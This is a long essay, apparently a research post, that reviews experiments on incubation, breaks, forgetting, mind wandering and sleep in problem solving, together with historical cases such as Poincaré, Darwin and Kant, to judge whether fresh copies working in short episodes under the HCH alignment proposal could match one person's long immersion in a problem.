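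The true effect may be smaller than these averages because of publication bias. Kaplan and Davidson warned that reviewers will undercount failures if journals are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing. Nearly three-quarters of the experiments in Dodds and colleagues' count reported some benefit, which is suspicious because an experiment with 30 people in each group should detect a true effect of 0.3 only about one time in five. Some experiments were larger, and others gave each person many problems, which makes a small effect easier to detect. But experimenters could also measure success in several ways, which gave them more chances to find a benefit. In 1968, for example, Fulgosi and Guilford scored both the number and the originality of people's ideas and, by Dodds and colleagues' account, found an effect only on originality. Averaging many such experiments makes the estimate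 more precise but does not remove the bias. Breaks probably help somewhat, but they are unlikely to help by much more than the averages suggest.

### Which problems and which breaks

The average also covers different kinds of task, and breaks help more with some than with others. In a divergent task, people list as many ideas as they can, such as unusual uses for a brick, and there is no single right answer. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more with these tasks than with insight problems, whether the problems used words or pictures. Gilhooly and colleagues give the average effect for divergent tasks as 0.65, so a typical person who took a break did better than about 74% of those who didn't. But the argument against HCH is about problems that need a new representation, and finding an unusual use for a brick doesn't require one, so the largest effects come from the least relevant tasks.

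In Sio and Ormerod's analysis, a break helped more after longer preparation, as Silveira had also found. This gives critics of HCH some support, since it suggests that a break can't replace the work that comes before it. But the preparation in these studies was short. Thirteen minutes was enough for a break to help with the chain problem, and Fulgosi and Guilford found a benefit after two minutes of listing consequences of an imaginary event. Kaplan and Davidson suggest that solvers need the time to become familiar with the elements of a problem, so problems with more unfamiliar elements should need more preparation, which could take months for a new field of mathematics.

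The evidence about what to do during the break is less consistent. Sio and Ormerod found smaller effects when people spent the break on a demanding task. For word puzzles, an easy task worked better than rest. In the more recent analysis by Liu and colleagues, how demanding the task was made no clear difference. In 1976, Olton and Johnson found no benefit when they gave eight groups different things to do during a 15-minute break from a geometrical puzzle, including resting, counting backwards in threes, reviewing the problem and listening to a lecture on how to escape from a fixed way of thinking.

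Few experimenters have compared breaks of different lengths directly. The table shows the main comparisons that Dodds and colleagues report.

| Task | Work before the break | Breaks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of an imaginary event | 2 minutes | 10 or 20 minutes | 20 minutes gave more original ideas |
| Consequences of an imaginary event | 2 minutes | 30 or 60 minutes | 30 minutes gave more ideas; 60 did no better than no break |
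| Uses for a fictional product | 12 minutes | 20 or 30 minutes | 30 minutes did better |
| Silveira's chains, first experiment | 3 or 13 minutes | 30 minutes or 3.5 hours | 14 of 25 people solved it after the short break, 16 of 24 after the long one |
| Anagrams | 15 seconds each | 20 minutes or 24 hours | Only 24 hours did better than continuous work |

Dodds and colleagues infer that the benefit peaks at about 30 minutes, falls as the break approaches an hour and rises again beyond three and a half hours. That is a lot to infer from so few experiments. Most of the experiments with short breaks had people list ideas, while most of those with long breaks had them solve puzzles, so the dip around an hour may reflect the tasks. The difference between Silveira's two groups could easily be due to chance.

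### Deciding when to stop

In most of these studies, the experimenters chose when to interrupt, whereas people at work usually choose for themselves. A badly timed interruption could disrupt work that is going well. In a 1969 experiment by Murray and Denny, a five-minute interruption slowed down the better problem solvers and sped up the weaker ones. Dominowski and Jenrick found some signs of the opposite pattern in 1972 with a harder puzzle. Dodds and colleagues suggest that the better solvers in the first experiment were still making progress when the break came, while those in the second were stuck. If so, people should stop when they reach an impasse, which they can do if they choose the moment themselves.

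But people don't always notice that they are stuck. Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason (2017) gave people two creative tasks and a fixed amount of time. Some had to alternate continually between the tasks, some switched once halfway through, and some switched when they liked. Those who alternated continually did best, both at producing many ideas and at finding single correct answers. People who choose when to switch do so too rarely, and the researchers explain in Columbia Business School's *Stop stressing so much about multitasking* that people who feel they are "in a groove" are often producing versions of the same idea.

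People may notice when they have run out of ideas but not when their ideas have become repetitive. In that case, they would do better if someone else made them switch before they felt stuck. HCH allows this, because a deliberator can follow a timetable that a copy has drawn up.

Attempts to repeat the switching finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *"Switching On" creativity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that new data from Parsons and colleagues in 2025 supported the original hypothesis. Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh (2024), in *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving*, ran two studies with problems that ask for one word that goes with three others. For "stick", "maker" and "point", the answer is "match". Switching didn't increase the number of correct answers, although it may have made people faster and led them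 to search more widely. Since Lu and colleagues had reported a gain on problems of this kind, the benefit for problems with one right answer remains doubtful.

A break may help even when it comes before any work on the problem. Gilhooly and colleagues asked 184 students to list new uses for a brick. One group worked for five minutes, spent four minutes on anagrams or on rotating shapes in their heads, and then worked for two more. Another group did the four-minute task straight after hearing the instructions and then worked for seven minutes. Both groups did better than students who worked for seven minutes without a break, and those who took the break first gained more. They hadn't started on the problem, so the break can't have helped by freeing them from a failed approach. However, the result concerns only a divergent task, and several research teams have failed to reproduce a similar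 benefit for decisions.

### Breaks inside an episode

Apart from Patrick's diaries, nearly all the breaks in these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few hours. A deliberator with one day has time for any of those, including Silveira's three and a half hours and the working periods before and after it. One of Ought's 15-minute workers could take Gilhooly and colleagues' four-minute break but not Silveira's. Someone with a few days, as in Christiano's considered judgment, could also leave an anagram until the next day.

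However, the standard experiment favors breaks, because the group that takes one gets as much working time as the control group and finishes later. If a deliberator's episode has a fixed length, every hour off is an hour less work. A few experiments come closer to this situation. Dreistadt (1969) gave everyone 20 minutes for a puzzle, and the break group spent eight of those minutes away from it. The break by itself made no difference, although on one of the two puzzles it seemed to help people who could also see pictures resembling the solution. In Gall and Mendelsohn (1967), people who worked without a break had five minutes for each word problem they had failed earlier, and they solved more than people who took a 25-minute break and had two minutes for each.

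In 1988, Browne and Cruse compared people who took a break with two control groups, one matched for working time and the other for total time. People who worked for 10 minutes, relaxed to music for 5 and worked for another 10 did better than people who worked for 20 minutes, but no better than people who worked for 25. In that experiment, a 5-minute rest helped about as much as 5 more minutes of work, so a deliberator with a strict time limit would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

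Working on something else during the break avoids losing that time. In an experiment for his dissertation, Craig Kaplan gave everyone 10 minutes on each of five tasks, one of which was to list the consequences of an imaginary event. People who finished each task before starting the next listed an average of 15.7 consequences. People who left every task partly done and came back to it later listed 20.4 in the same total time. A deliberator has only one question, but it could alternate between parts of it or use the break to read what other copies have written.

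These results weaken the second premise in one respect. If people reached new representations through unbroken concentration, interruptions should reduce the number of solutions, but when working time is held equal, interruptions more often increase it. So the division of work into short stretches isn't in itself a reason to object to HCH. Critics can accept interruptions and still claim that one person has to return to the problem many times over months. No controlled experiment has tested that claim.

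The comparison that favours them most is Kaplan and Davidson's, between the length of a break and the length of the work before it. Across the simplest studies, a break seemed to help on its own when it was 6 to 16 times as long as the preparation. If that ratio held for larger problems, three hours of preparation would need a break of at least 18 hours, which nearly fills a one-day episode, and a month of preparation would need at least half a year. But the ratio comes from four experiments on small tasks, in which the experimenters chose both times in advance. In a fifth, people benefited from a 30-minute break after 12 minutes of work, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. There is little reason to expect any fixed ratio to hold from minutes to months, especially since someone who returns after half a year has usually learned other things in the meantime.

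## Why breaks help and whether a fresh person would do as well

A deliberator with no time for a break could hand the problem to another copy, who comes to it fresh. Whether that works as well as a break depends on why breaks help. If people succeed after a break because they have forgotten a mistake, a copy who never made the mistake should succeed too. But if their minds kept working on the problem during the break, the copy won't have the results of that work.

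Suppose a person has failed to solve a problem and has a fixed amount of working time left. Let c be the chance that the problem is solved if they keep working without a break, r the chance if they take a break first, and f the chance if a fresh copy of them takes over with their notes. Experiments on incubation measure r − c, which is usually positive but modest. For HCH, the more important difference is r − f, the loss from replacing a rested solver with a fresh one.

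### Five explanations and their predictions

The psychologists Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship attribute the benefit of breaks to relief from fixation, in which a wrong idea blocks the right one. They think the wrong idea fades from memory during the break. Segal thinks shifting attention away from the problem is enough, even if nothing fades, because the solver makes a new start on returning. Others propose that during a break people come across useful cues, keep thinking about the problem when they should be doing something else, or work on it unconsciously. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that several of these could happen in the same break.

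| Why the break helps | Position of a fresh copy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The solver forgets a wrong idea | Never had the idea | f is at least as high as r |
| The solver's attention leaves the problem | Makes a new start, but may choose the approach that has already failed | f equals r if the notes name the failed approach |
| The solver meets a useful cue | Didn't have the problem in mind when the cue appeared | f is lower, unless somebody shows the copy the cue |
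| The solver goes on thinking consciously | Has missed some minutes of thought | f is lower until the copy has had the same minutes |
| The solver's mind works unconsciously | Lacks the results | f is lower |

All these predictions assume that the notes contain everything the first solver consciously learned. If the notes leave some of it out, f will be lower under every explanation. The finding that breaks help more after longer preparation is consistent with both forgetting and unconscious work, because longer preparation gives people more time to become fixated and the unconscious more material to work on.

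### Forgetting and new starts

Smith and Blankenship tested their account by deliberately giving people wrong ideas. In a 1991 experiment that Dodds and colleagues describe, people had 30 seconds for each of 20 problems in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, as "match" goes with "stick", "maker" and "point". Some people also saw misleading clues. Everyone then tried the problems again without clues, either immediately or after reading a story for five minutes. The break helped only the people who had seen misleading clues. In an earlier experiment with picture puzzles made of words, people who worked without a break were more likely to remember the misleading clue afterwards than people who took one.

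These results favour replacing the solver with a fresh copy over giving the solver a break. If a break only removes a wrong idea, a fresh copy should do about as well as a rested solver, because it starts without that idea.

Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, went further and removed the wrong ideas without a break. They showed 72 people lists of 16 words, one word at a time, and told them after each word to remember or forget it. Six words on each list were misleading associations for the word problems that came next. One group was told to remember the misleading words and the other to forget them. Both groups also solved control problems unrelated to the lists.

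| Group | Misleading words recalled at the end | Problems with misleading words solved | Control problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to remember them | 41.5% | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| Told to forget them | 15.7% | 36.7% | 37.6% |

The misleading words lowered the first group's score by 16 percentage points and the second group's by only one. Part of this difference comes from the second group's lower score on the control problems, which may be due to chance. But the second group also did better on the problems with misleading words, and across both groups, people who recalled more of those words tended to have a larger drop in score. So forgetting can be enough, at least when the wrong idea is a single word that an experimenter supplied a few minutes earlier.

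A break doesn't always cause this forgetting. In 1972 Dominowski and Jenrick asked people to build a hat rack from two boards and a clamp, which requires wedging the boards between floor and ceiling. After a three-minute break, 73% of people went back to the approach they had just left. Only 4 of the 62 participants solved the problem. When a break is too short for someone to forget the wrong idea, giving the problem to a new person might help more than the break does.

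Kaplan also found a remedy other than a break. He gave people measuring problems with water jugs that one formula could solve, then others that also had a simpler solution. People were less likely to cling to the old formula if they took a break between the two sets, or if they had no break but spent two minutes thinking up possible methods before tackling each problem.

Segal's own experiment, as Gilhooly reports it, used a square with a parallelogram laid over it. People had to find the sum of the two areas, which becomes easy once they see the figure as two right-angled triangles that slide together into a rectangle. They worked until they felt stuck, then spent 4 or 12 minutes on a crossword or a newspaper. A break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. If wrong ideas faded gradually, the longer break should have helped more, although the effect of eight extra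 minutes may be too small to detect.

According to Segal, rested solvers know that their first approach failed and can start somewhere else. A fresh copy would probably start with the square and the parallelogram, as the first solver did. The first solver could warn the copy against this in one line of notes, but the copy would still have to find the triangles.

### Cues and continued thinking

Archimedes is supposed to have noticed the water rise in his bath because he already had the crown in mind. Sarnoff Mednick and two colleagues produced a similar effect in 1964. They picked ten word problems that each participant had failed and used simple analogies to bring the answers to five of them to mind. Participants then solved more of those five than of the other five. In a second experiment, people who received such cues again did better, but a 24-hour break made no difference.

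The evidence that people benefit from cues they come across by accident is weaker. In Dreistadt's experiment with pictures on the wall, most people were unaware or only vaguely aware that the pictures had helped them. Olton and Johnson used one of the same puzzles and found no benefit from the pictures.

If cues explain much of the benefit of long breaks, HCH has a problem. A scientist who keeps a question in mind for a year comes across thousands of things that might bear on it, while a deliberator sees only what is in the workspace or what it asks for. Other copies could search for cues, but they would have to recognise them. And someone who doesn't know what prompted an idea can't record the cue in the notes.

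Of the explanations for why breaks help, continued conscious thinking should worry defenders of HCH least, because a fresh copy can do the extra thinking instead. Experiments also count against it. If people secretly thought about the main problem during a break, they should do worse at the task that fills the break. Gilhooly describes experiments in which people solved anagrams and rotated shapes in their heads during a break just as well as people who had no other problem to think about. One of these experiments measured eight correlations between performance on these tasks and later performance on the main problem. Six were positive, though divided attention should have made them negative. Gilhooly therefore rules the explanation out. That seems right for a few minutes of anagrams, but nobody can rule it out for breaks of weeks, when people can think about whatever they like.

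### Unconscious work

Gilhooly favours the explanation that people work on the problem unconsciously during a break. His main argument is that a break can help even before people have started, when they have no wrong idea to forget, as in his brick experiment. He also cites an experiment in which breaks helped less when the filler task competed for the same mental resources as the main task. Work with shapes helped people more on a verbal task, and work with words helped them more on a spatial one. If breaks helped by making people forget, a similar filler task should have helped more, since it interferes more with memory.

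The nature of this unconscious work matters for HCH. Gilhooly discusses a comparison by John Kounios and Mark Beeman, in which a man spends his office hours trying to unscramble a very long anagram. When he goes home, a colleague on the night shift continues the search and later telephones with the answer. If the unconscious resembled this colleague, a fresh copy could replace it, because HCH is good at continuing a systematic search from somebody's notes.

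Gilhooly rejects the comparison. Nobody can multiply 364 by 279 unconsciously, because the intermediate results have to be held in working memory, whose contents are conscious. Henri Poincaré had likewise observed that he never got the result of a long calculation from unconscious work. Gilhooly thinks instead that activity spreads along associations in memory while the goal stays active just below awareness. When an association fits the goal, the two strengthen each other until both become conscious. A pattern of half-active memories like this would be hard to write down, so a fresh copy would have to build its own.

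Unconscious work might not take long, given how well the early break worked in the brick experiment. A fresh copy could read the question, sort papers for four minutes and then begin, with little or no loss. The experiment is the clearest evidence separating unconscious work from forgetting, but it also suggests that a fresh copy can do that work itself, at least when the task is to list uses for a brick.

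### Wandering minds

The best-known evidence that a fresh person would do worse comes from Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*. They asked 145 students for unusual uses of two objects, with two minutes for each. One group then did an easy task with numbers for 12 minutes, another did a harder one, a third sat quietly and a fourth had no break. Afterwards everyone worked on the same two objects again and on two new ones. The easy-task group improved more in originality than the other three, but only on the old objects. A general boost to creativity should have helped with the new objects too, so the benefit seemed to require having already worked on the problem, which a fresh copy hasn't done.

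Baird and colleagues credited mind wandering for the benefit, because people reported more of it during the easy task than during the hard one. The difference was small, 2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale. People who sat quietly improved no more than people who had no break, although their minds were free to wander.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, ran two studies with 443 people and found no sign that mind wandering during a break improved their ideas. They asked people about once a minute what they were thinking about, which is more reliable than asking once at the end. However, people in the first study hadn't worked on the creative task before the filler task, so that study couldn't show whether a break helps specifically with problems people have already tried. Brosowsky,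 Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping About*, list five failed attempts to reproduce the result and conclude that it doesn't appear to be reliable. Jonathan Schooler worked on both this paper and the original experiment.

Brosowsky and colleagues still see promise in a study in which writers and physicists reported their most creative idea each day and what they were doing when it came. About 20% of their most significant ideas came while they were neither working nor pursuing the problem. But people spend much of the day that way, so ideas may have come less often per hour at those times than during work.

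Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, again compared old problems with new ones. They gave 85 people in China a task about unusual uses and a set of word problems, each interrupted by a break of about 15 minutes spent on an easy task. After the break people listed more uses, especially for the old objects, but those whose minds had wandered more did no better. On the word problems, people who noticed their minds wandering did better on easy old ones, and people whose minds wandered without their noticing did worse on new ones of medium difficulty. With so many combinations of task, difficulty and awareness, a few such results could be due to chance. Everyone took the break, so the gain on old objects may also reflect the extra time people had spent on them. Mind wandering is therefore not a good reason to expect a rested person to do better than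 a fresh one.

### Decisions and pupils

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a stronger claim about the unconscious, arguing that people make difficult choices better after a distraction than after careful thought. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested this with 399 students under the conditions that supporters of the claim had recommended. The students read 12 facts about each of four cars or flats, then either thought about the choice or searched for hidden words for three minutes. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the word search, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

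Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from this and earlier studies. Only 12 showed a significant advantage for distraction, and these came from the smaller studies. The average advantage was 0.15 standard deviations, but it shrank to 0.02 after correcting for results that researchers had probably left unpublished. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) found no reliable benefit for medical decisions either.

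Other results are more favourable. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, found the advantage in two of three experiments. *Not Merely Experiential* (2017) reports that distracted people were better at judging potential roommates, but not at choosing one. At most, the unconscious seems to give a small and unreliable advantage in weighing facts that people already have. These results don't rule out that the unconscious can find a new representation, but they remove one of the main reasons for thinking it is powerful.

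*The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to observe unconscious work on an insight problem. Its puzzle has three boxes. One holds two white balls, one holds two black balls, and one holds a ball of each colour. Somebody has rearranged the labels so that every one is wrong. The solver must work out what each box holds by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball is enough if it comes from the box labelled "one white, one black". That label is wrong, so if the ball is white, the box must hold two white balls, and the contents of the other two follow because their labels are also wrong.

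None of the 40 people who tried this puzzle solved it in the first four minutes. They then did simple sums for eight minutes and returned to the puzzle for as long as they liked, and 11 of them solved it. A camera measured their pupils during the sums, because pupils widen with mental effort. The pupils of people who later failed, and of 42 people who had never seen the puzzle, gradually shrank as the sums became routine, but those of the 11 solvers stayed wide. All three groups did about equally well at the sums, so Macchi and colleagues inferred that the solvers were working on the puzzle unconsciously.

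Other explanations fit equally well. People who stay alert through eight minutes of sums may also persist with a hard puzzle. Macchi and colleagues acknowledge that pupils respond to things besides unconscious thought, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). They also did not test anyone who worked on the puzzle without a break, so the 11 solutions may have had nothing to do with the sums.

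### Sleep

Sleep provides better evidence that a rested person has something a fresh one lacks. *Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner et al., 2004) used a task with strings made from three digits. At each step, people combine two digits. If the two are the same, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, the answer is the third digit. People work through seven steps without knowing that the last answer always equals the second. Anyone who notices this can skip most of the steps.

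Wagner and colleagues had people practise a task with a hidden shortcut and return to it eight hours later. Of those who slept in between, 59% found the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. Sleep made no such difference to people who hadn't practised first. Those people resembled fresh copies, since they were rested but new to the task. Notes wouldn't have helped them much, because the people who practised couldn't have written down a rule they hadn't noticed. However, each group had only 22 people, and later studies have had less consistent results.

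Svenja Brodt and colleagues found in *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving* (2018) that people solved more riddles after a break, but that sleeping during the break gave no further benefit. Célia Lacaux and colleagues, in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), used the digit task again, with a 20-minute rest. Among people who drifted into the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply. Anika Löwe and colleagues, in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task* (2025), found nearly the reverse with moving dots whose colour revealed the answer. After a 20-minute nap, 86% of the deeper sleepers noticed the colour rule, compared with 64% of the light sleepers and 56% of those who stayed awake.

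Both nap studies compared people who fell asleep with people who didn't, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The conflicting results on which stage of sleep helps also suggest that some of the reported differences are due to chance. If sleep does help, a deliberator with a day can nap or even sleep for a night, but Ought's 15-minute workers would not get this benefit, however long the chain of workers.

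### The missing comparison

None of the 39 experiments that Dodds and colleagues review replaced the solver during the break, and neither did the later studies of forgetting, mind wandering and sleep, so nobody in this literature has measured r − f.

The nearest substitute is to give a rested person both old and new problems, as Baird and colleagues did, and as Goldman, Wolters and Winograd did in a 1992 experiment with anagrams. After the break, people had 35 seconds for each anagram they hadn't solved and for each of 12 new ones. They did better on the old anagrams, but they had already worked on those before the break, so the advantage may come from the extra time, which a fresh copy could also be given.

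Macchi and colleagues' puzzle allows another rough comparison. None of the 40 people, all fresh, solved it in their first four minutes. If a fresh person had more than about a 7% chance of solving it in that time, the chance of 40 failures would be less than 1 in 20. When the same people came back, 28% solved it. A relay of people who each worked for four minutes and left no notes would presumably do badly at this puzzle. But the second attempt had no time limit, so the success rate may have risen because people worked longer rather than because the same people returned.

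A proper test would take people who had failed at a problem, let some continue, let some rest, and replace the others with newcomers who received their notes. The newcomers would have to be different people, whereas HCH uses copies of the same person. They might find the notes harder to follow, which would make replacement look less effective than it would be in HCH, but they would also bring different habits, which would make it look more effective.

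### Notes that pass on a wrong idea

If breaks help because people forget, a fresh copy may lose its advantage once it reads the notes. David Jansson and Steven Smith showed this danger in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked engineers and engineering students to design everyday objects and showed some of them an example. Those who saw the example used its features more often than the others did, including its flaws and features that the instructions had forbidden.

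Single words can have a similar effect, as they did for the people in Gauselmann and Tempel's experiment who had to remember the misleading words. A copy who reads a list of its predecessor's attempts is in much the same position, except that the list labels the attempts as failures. Jansson and Smith's result suggests that such a warning won't always prevent the effect.

However, correct notes can help far more than a break. When Dominowski and Jenrick told people that the ceiling was part of the hat rack, nearly everyone solved the problem, compared with about a quarter of those who had a break but no hint. Even a record of failures can contain a clue, such as which squares are left over after failed attempts to cover the mutilated checkerboard.

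A deliberator in HCH can avoid choosing between these risks by giving the notes to some copies and only the question to others, then comparing the answers. It is also easier to withhold a wrong idea from a copy than to make a person forget one, but this works only for ideas that came from the notes.

### Copies with the same habits

In Smith and Blankenship's experiments, the experimenter supplied the wrong idea, so any newcomer would have been free of it. Many impasses come instead from what people learned long before they saw the problem. People fail at matchstick equations because they all learned the same rules of arithmetic at school. A fresh copy learned those rules too, so although it would not carry over the last hour's mistakes, it would still have the habits that led to them.

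The three boxes puzzle shows how strongly such a shared start can affect people. In an earlier study by Giuseppe Mosconi, only 15% of people solved the puzzle in its usual wording, which mentions the balls first and so draws attention away from the labels. How much 20 fresh copies of one person would help depends on why so few people succeed. If everybody has a 15% chance on each attempt, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. But if 15% of people always see the importance of the labels and the rest never do, 20 copies of a randomly chosen person have the same 15% chance as one. Experiments that give each person the puzzle once can't distinguish these cases. The truth is probably somewhere between them, in which case 20 copies of one person would do worse than 20 strangers.

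Mosconi also found a remedy that needs neither a break nor a fresh person. When he described the labels before the balls, 60% of people solved the puzzle. He knew the answer when he rewrote it, but a deliberator could use this method without knowing the answer. It could send out several versions of a question, each beginning with a different object, and the copies' shared habits would lead them to different starting points. This can work when the question already contains everything the solver needs, as the boxes puzzle does. It helps less when the missing idea is one that nobody has yet put into words.

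## How long historical breakthroughs took

The experiments described so far lasted hours, or at most a few weeks, but the claim that people reach new representations only through long immersion is about work that takes months or years. Psychologists can't reproduce such work in a laboratory, so the evidence has to come from history. Three famous cases differ greatly in length. Henri Poincaré had most of his main ideas about a new class of functions within about four months. Charles Darwin reached natural selection nearly seven years after his voyage began, and Immanuel Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* eleven years after his dissertation.

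### Poincaré in the summer of 1880

In 1879 the Academy of Sciences in Paris offered a prize for an important advance in the theory of linear differential equations. Poincaré, then in his mid-twenties and teaching in Caen, entered the competition. He described this work 28 years later in a lecture, *L'Invention Mathématique*, and his account has become the standard example of sudden insight.

The functions he was studying come from equations with two basic solutions, w₁ and w₂. Let ζ = w₁(z)/w₂(z). If z travels around a singular point of the equation and returns to its starting place, the two solutions mix, and ζ comes back as (aζ + b)/(cζ + d), where the constants depend on the path. Each z therefore has many values of ζ. In the other direction, z can be a single-valued function of ζ that repeats itself:

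z(ζ) = z((aζ + b)/(cζ + d))

Fuchsian functions repeat under a wider family of transformations than a sine wave, which repeats after a fixed shift. Poincaré named them after Lazarus Fuchs, the German mathematician whose paper had prompted his work.

By his own account, Henri Poincaré spent 15 days trying to prove that Fuchsian functions could not exist, working an hour or two a day. One night black coffee kept him awake, and by morning he had established that some do exist. He then went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

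*Poincaré and the idea of a group* (Gray, 2012) explains what Poincaré gained from this idea. Each function comes with a net of triangles. If the angles of a triangle are 90°, 60° and 30°, which add up to 180°, the net covers the ordinary plane. If they are 90°, 45° and 30°, which add up to 165°, the triangles have curved sides and all lie inside a circle. These triangles differ in size by ordinary measurements, but in non-Euclidean geometry they are all copies of one triangle, and the transformations move one copy onto another. This is a clear case of restructuring because Poincaré changed only his description of the functions.

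Two more sudden ideas followed. After making no progress on some questions in number theory, Poincaré went to the seaside, where he realised on a cliff walk that certain transformations in number theory were also transformations of non-Euclidean geometry. This led him to many more Fuchsian functions. Later, during military service, the solution to his last major difficulty came to him in the street.

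Documents from 1880 show that most of this happened quickly. Nabonnand, in *Lazarus Fuchs*, cites evidence that Poincaré received Fuchs's paper in early May and that Poincaré's prize essay reached the Academy on 28 May. Gray dates the sleepless night to between 29 May and 19 June, and the omnibus trip probably to the same period. On 28 June Poincaré sent the Academy a 70-page supplement that already used non-Euclidean geometry. The idea on the cliff came in August. The rest took longer, and Gray (2010), in *Poincaré and complex function theory*, estimates that Poincaré worked on the subject for about four years.

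Poincaré's 15 days of failed attempts add up to 15 to 30 hours of work, which would fit into Christiano's few days of considered judgment. Poincaré thought that sudden ideas need "some days" of deliberate effort beforehand. His story also fits Wallas's four stages, but Wallas drew on it when he devised them, so the fit is not independent support for the stages.

The cliff walk is more favourable to critics of HCH. Poincaré had been studying the number theory separately, and had sent the Academy a note on it that same June. If one copy of him had worked on number theory and another on differential equations, neither would have had a reason to compare the two subjects unless a third copy asked. But the comparison only required knowing both sets of transformations, and Poincaré had written about both by the end of June.

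Other people contributed a good deal. Charles Hermite had proposed the prize question, Fuchs supplied the starting point, and the founding papers of non-Euclidean geometry had been available in French since the 1860s. Some of the results weren't new. Poincaré accepted in a letter to Felix Klein of 15 June 1881 that Klein had noticed some of them earlier, and a second letter a week later suggests that Poincaré had unknowingly repeated work by Hermann Schwarz.

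### Darwin's notebooks

Darwin says in his autobiography that he happened to read Thomas Malthus "for amusement" and that the idea of natural selection "at once struck" him (quoted in Memorial University's *Malthus On Population*). His notebooks show a much slower process, which the psychologist Howard Gruber spent about 20 years reconstructing. *Creativity, Psychology and the History of Science* (Gruber and Bödeker, 2005) collects his papers on it.

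Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836, worked mostly on geology, and returned without a theory of evolution. He didn't know enough anatomy to analyse his fossils, and he hadn't labelled his Galápagos finches well enough to tell which island each came from. In early 1837 the ornithologist John Gould worked out which of the birds were separate species. The anatomist Richard Owen found that the fossils included a rodent the size of a rhinoceros and an anteater the size of a horse, which linked the extinct animals of South America to its living ones.

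Darwin opened his first notebook on the origin of species that summer and tried several theories over the next 15 months. In one, new species appeared as old ones died out, so the number of species stayed constant. The second notebook contains no clear theory, and Gruber thinks Darwin was baffled by then. In August 1838 Darwin wrote that there must be some law by which animals improve, then noted that fish had not improved and added three question marks.

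On 28 September 1838, Darwin read Malthus's argument that population grows until it runs short of food. In his notebook entry, quoted in Friends of Charles Darwin's *28-Sep-1838*, he compared this pressure to "a hundred thousand wedges" that force well-adapted forms into the gaps in nature and push weaker ones out. According to Gruber, Darwin had already had this idea, or come close to it, several times, and it took about two more months to dominate his thinking. Gruber also estimates that Darwin had an insight worth recording almost every day. If so, the theory of natural selection grew out of many small changes in his thinking, which supports the view that a chain of deliberators could reach such a breakthrough.

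Darwin worked on other problems alongside this one. In 1837 he presented papers on coral reefs and earthworms, and in July 1838 he started separate notebooks on human beings and the mind. He had worked out the coral theory by December 1835, and Gruber points out that it closely resembles natural selection. In both theories, living things multiply until something checks them, and this produces a continuous series of forms. Yet Darwin's first theory of evolution didn't have this structure. For almost three years he knew both the model and the problem it could help to solve without connecting them, so having everything in one mind isn't enough to ensure that someone connects it.

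Critics could answer that Gould, Owen and others had the same findings in 1837 and did not become evolutionists. But these men weren't looking for a theory of how species change, whereas a deliberator in HCH can tell a copy exactly what to look for.

The notebooks also show how hard it can be to take over someone's half-finished thinking. Gruber describes two historians who disagreed about a geological note from February 1835. One thought Darwin was beginning to see difficulties in Charles Lyell's account of extinction, while the other thought he was a convinced follower of Lyell. Gruber could find early forms of natural selection in the notebooks, but he knew what Darwin would eventually discover. A copy of Darwin would understand his shorthand better than a historian does, but wouldn't have that hindsight.

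Missing pages can be even more misleading. In *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species. Part III* (1960), de Beer concluded that Darwin hadn't read Malthus until October 1838, after finishing the third notebook. In *Part IV* (1960), he noted how little space Darwin then gave to Malthus and argued that Darwin had already reached the main idea independently. But Darwin had cut pages out of the third notebook. Scholars published the recovered pages in 1967, and these included his entry on Malthus from 28 September.

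### Wallace

Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently in February 1858. By his own later account, he had a fever in the Malay Archipelago when he remembered Malthus, whom he had read more than ten years before. He wrote a paper within days and sent it to Darwin. So the discovery did not depend on one exceptional person, or on anything only Darwin knew.

However, Wallace had also been thinking about the origin of species for over a decade and spent much of that time collecting animals in the Amazon and Southeast Asia, so his case gives some support to the claim about long immersion. In *Insight*, East cites the psychologist Gary Klein's observation that many people had read Malthus but only Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection. Malthus's essay had been in print for 40 years when Darwin read it. Most of its readers may have missed the idea because they lacked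 years of experience with plants and animals, or because they weren't interested in the question.

### Kant's silent decade

Kant is the strongest example for critics of HCH, because he wasn't waiting for evidence and already knew his field. He had taught philosophy for 15 years when a professorship opened in Königsberg. He wrote to Berlin about it the day after the mathematics professor died, in March 1770 (Kuehn 2014, *Silent Years (1770–1780)*). By August he had become professor of logic and metaphysics and defended the dissertation that the post required. In it he argued that the senses show things as they appear, while the intellect knows them as they are.

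Kant then published almost nothing until the *Critique* in 1781. In June 1771 he told his former student Marcus Herz that he was writing a book on the limits of sensibility and reason. In February 1772 he wrote to Herz that the dissertation had not explained how a concept that doesn't come from objects can still be true of them. He thought the answer would unlock all of metaphysics and expected to publish the first part in about three months, but he needed nine years. Like the people who rated how close they felt to solving insight puzzles, he could not tell how close he was to an answer.

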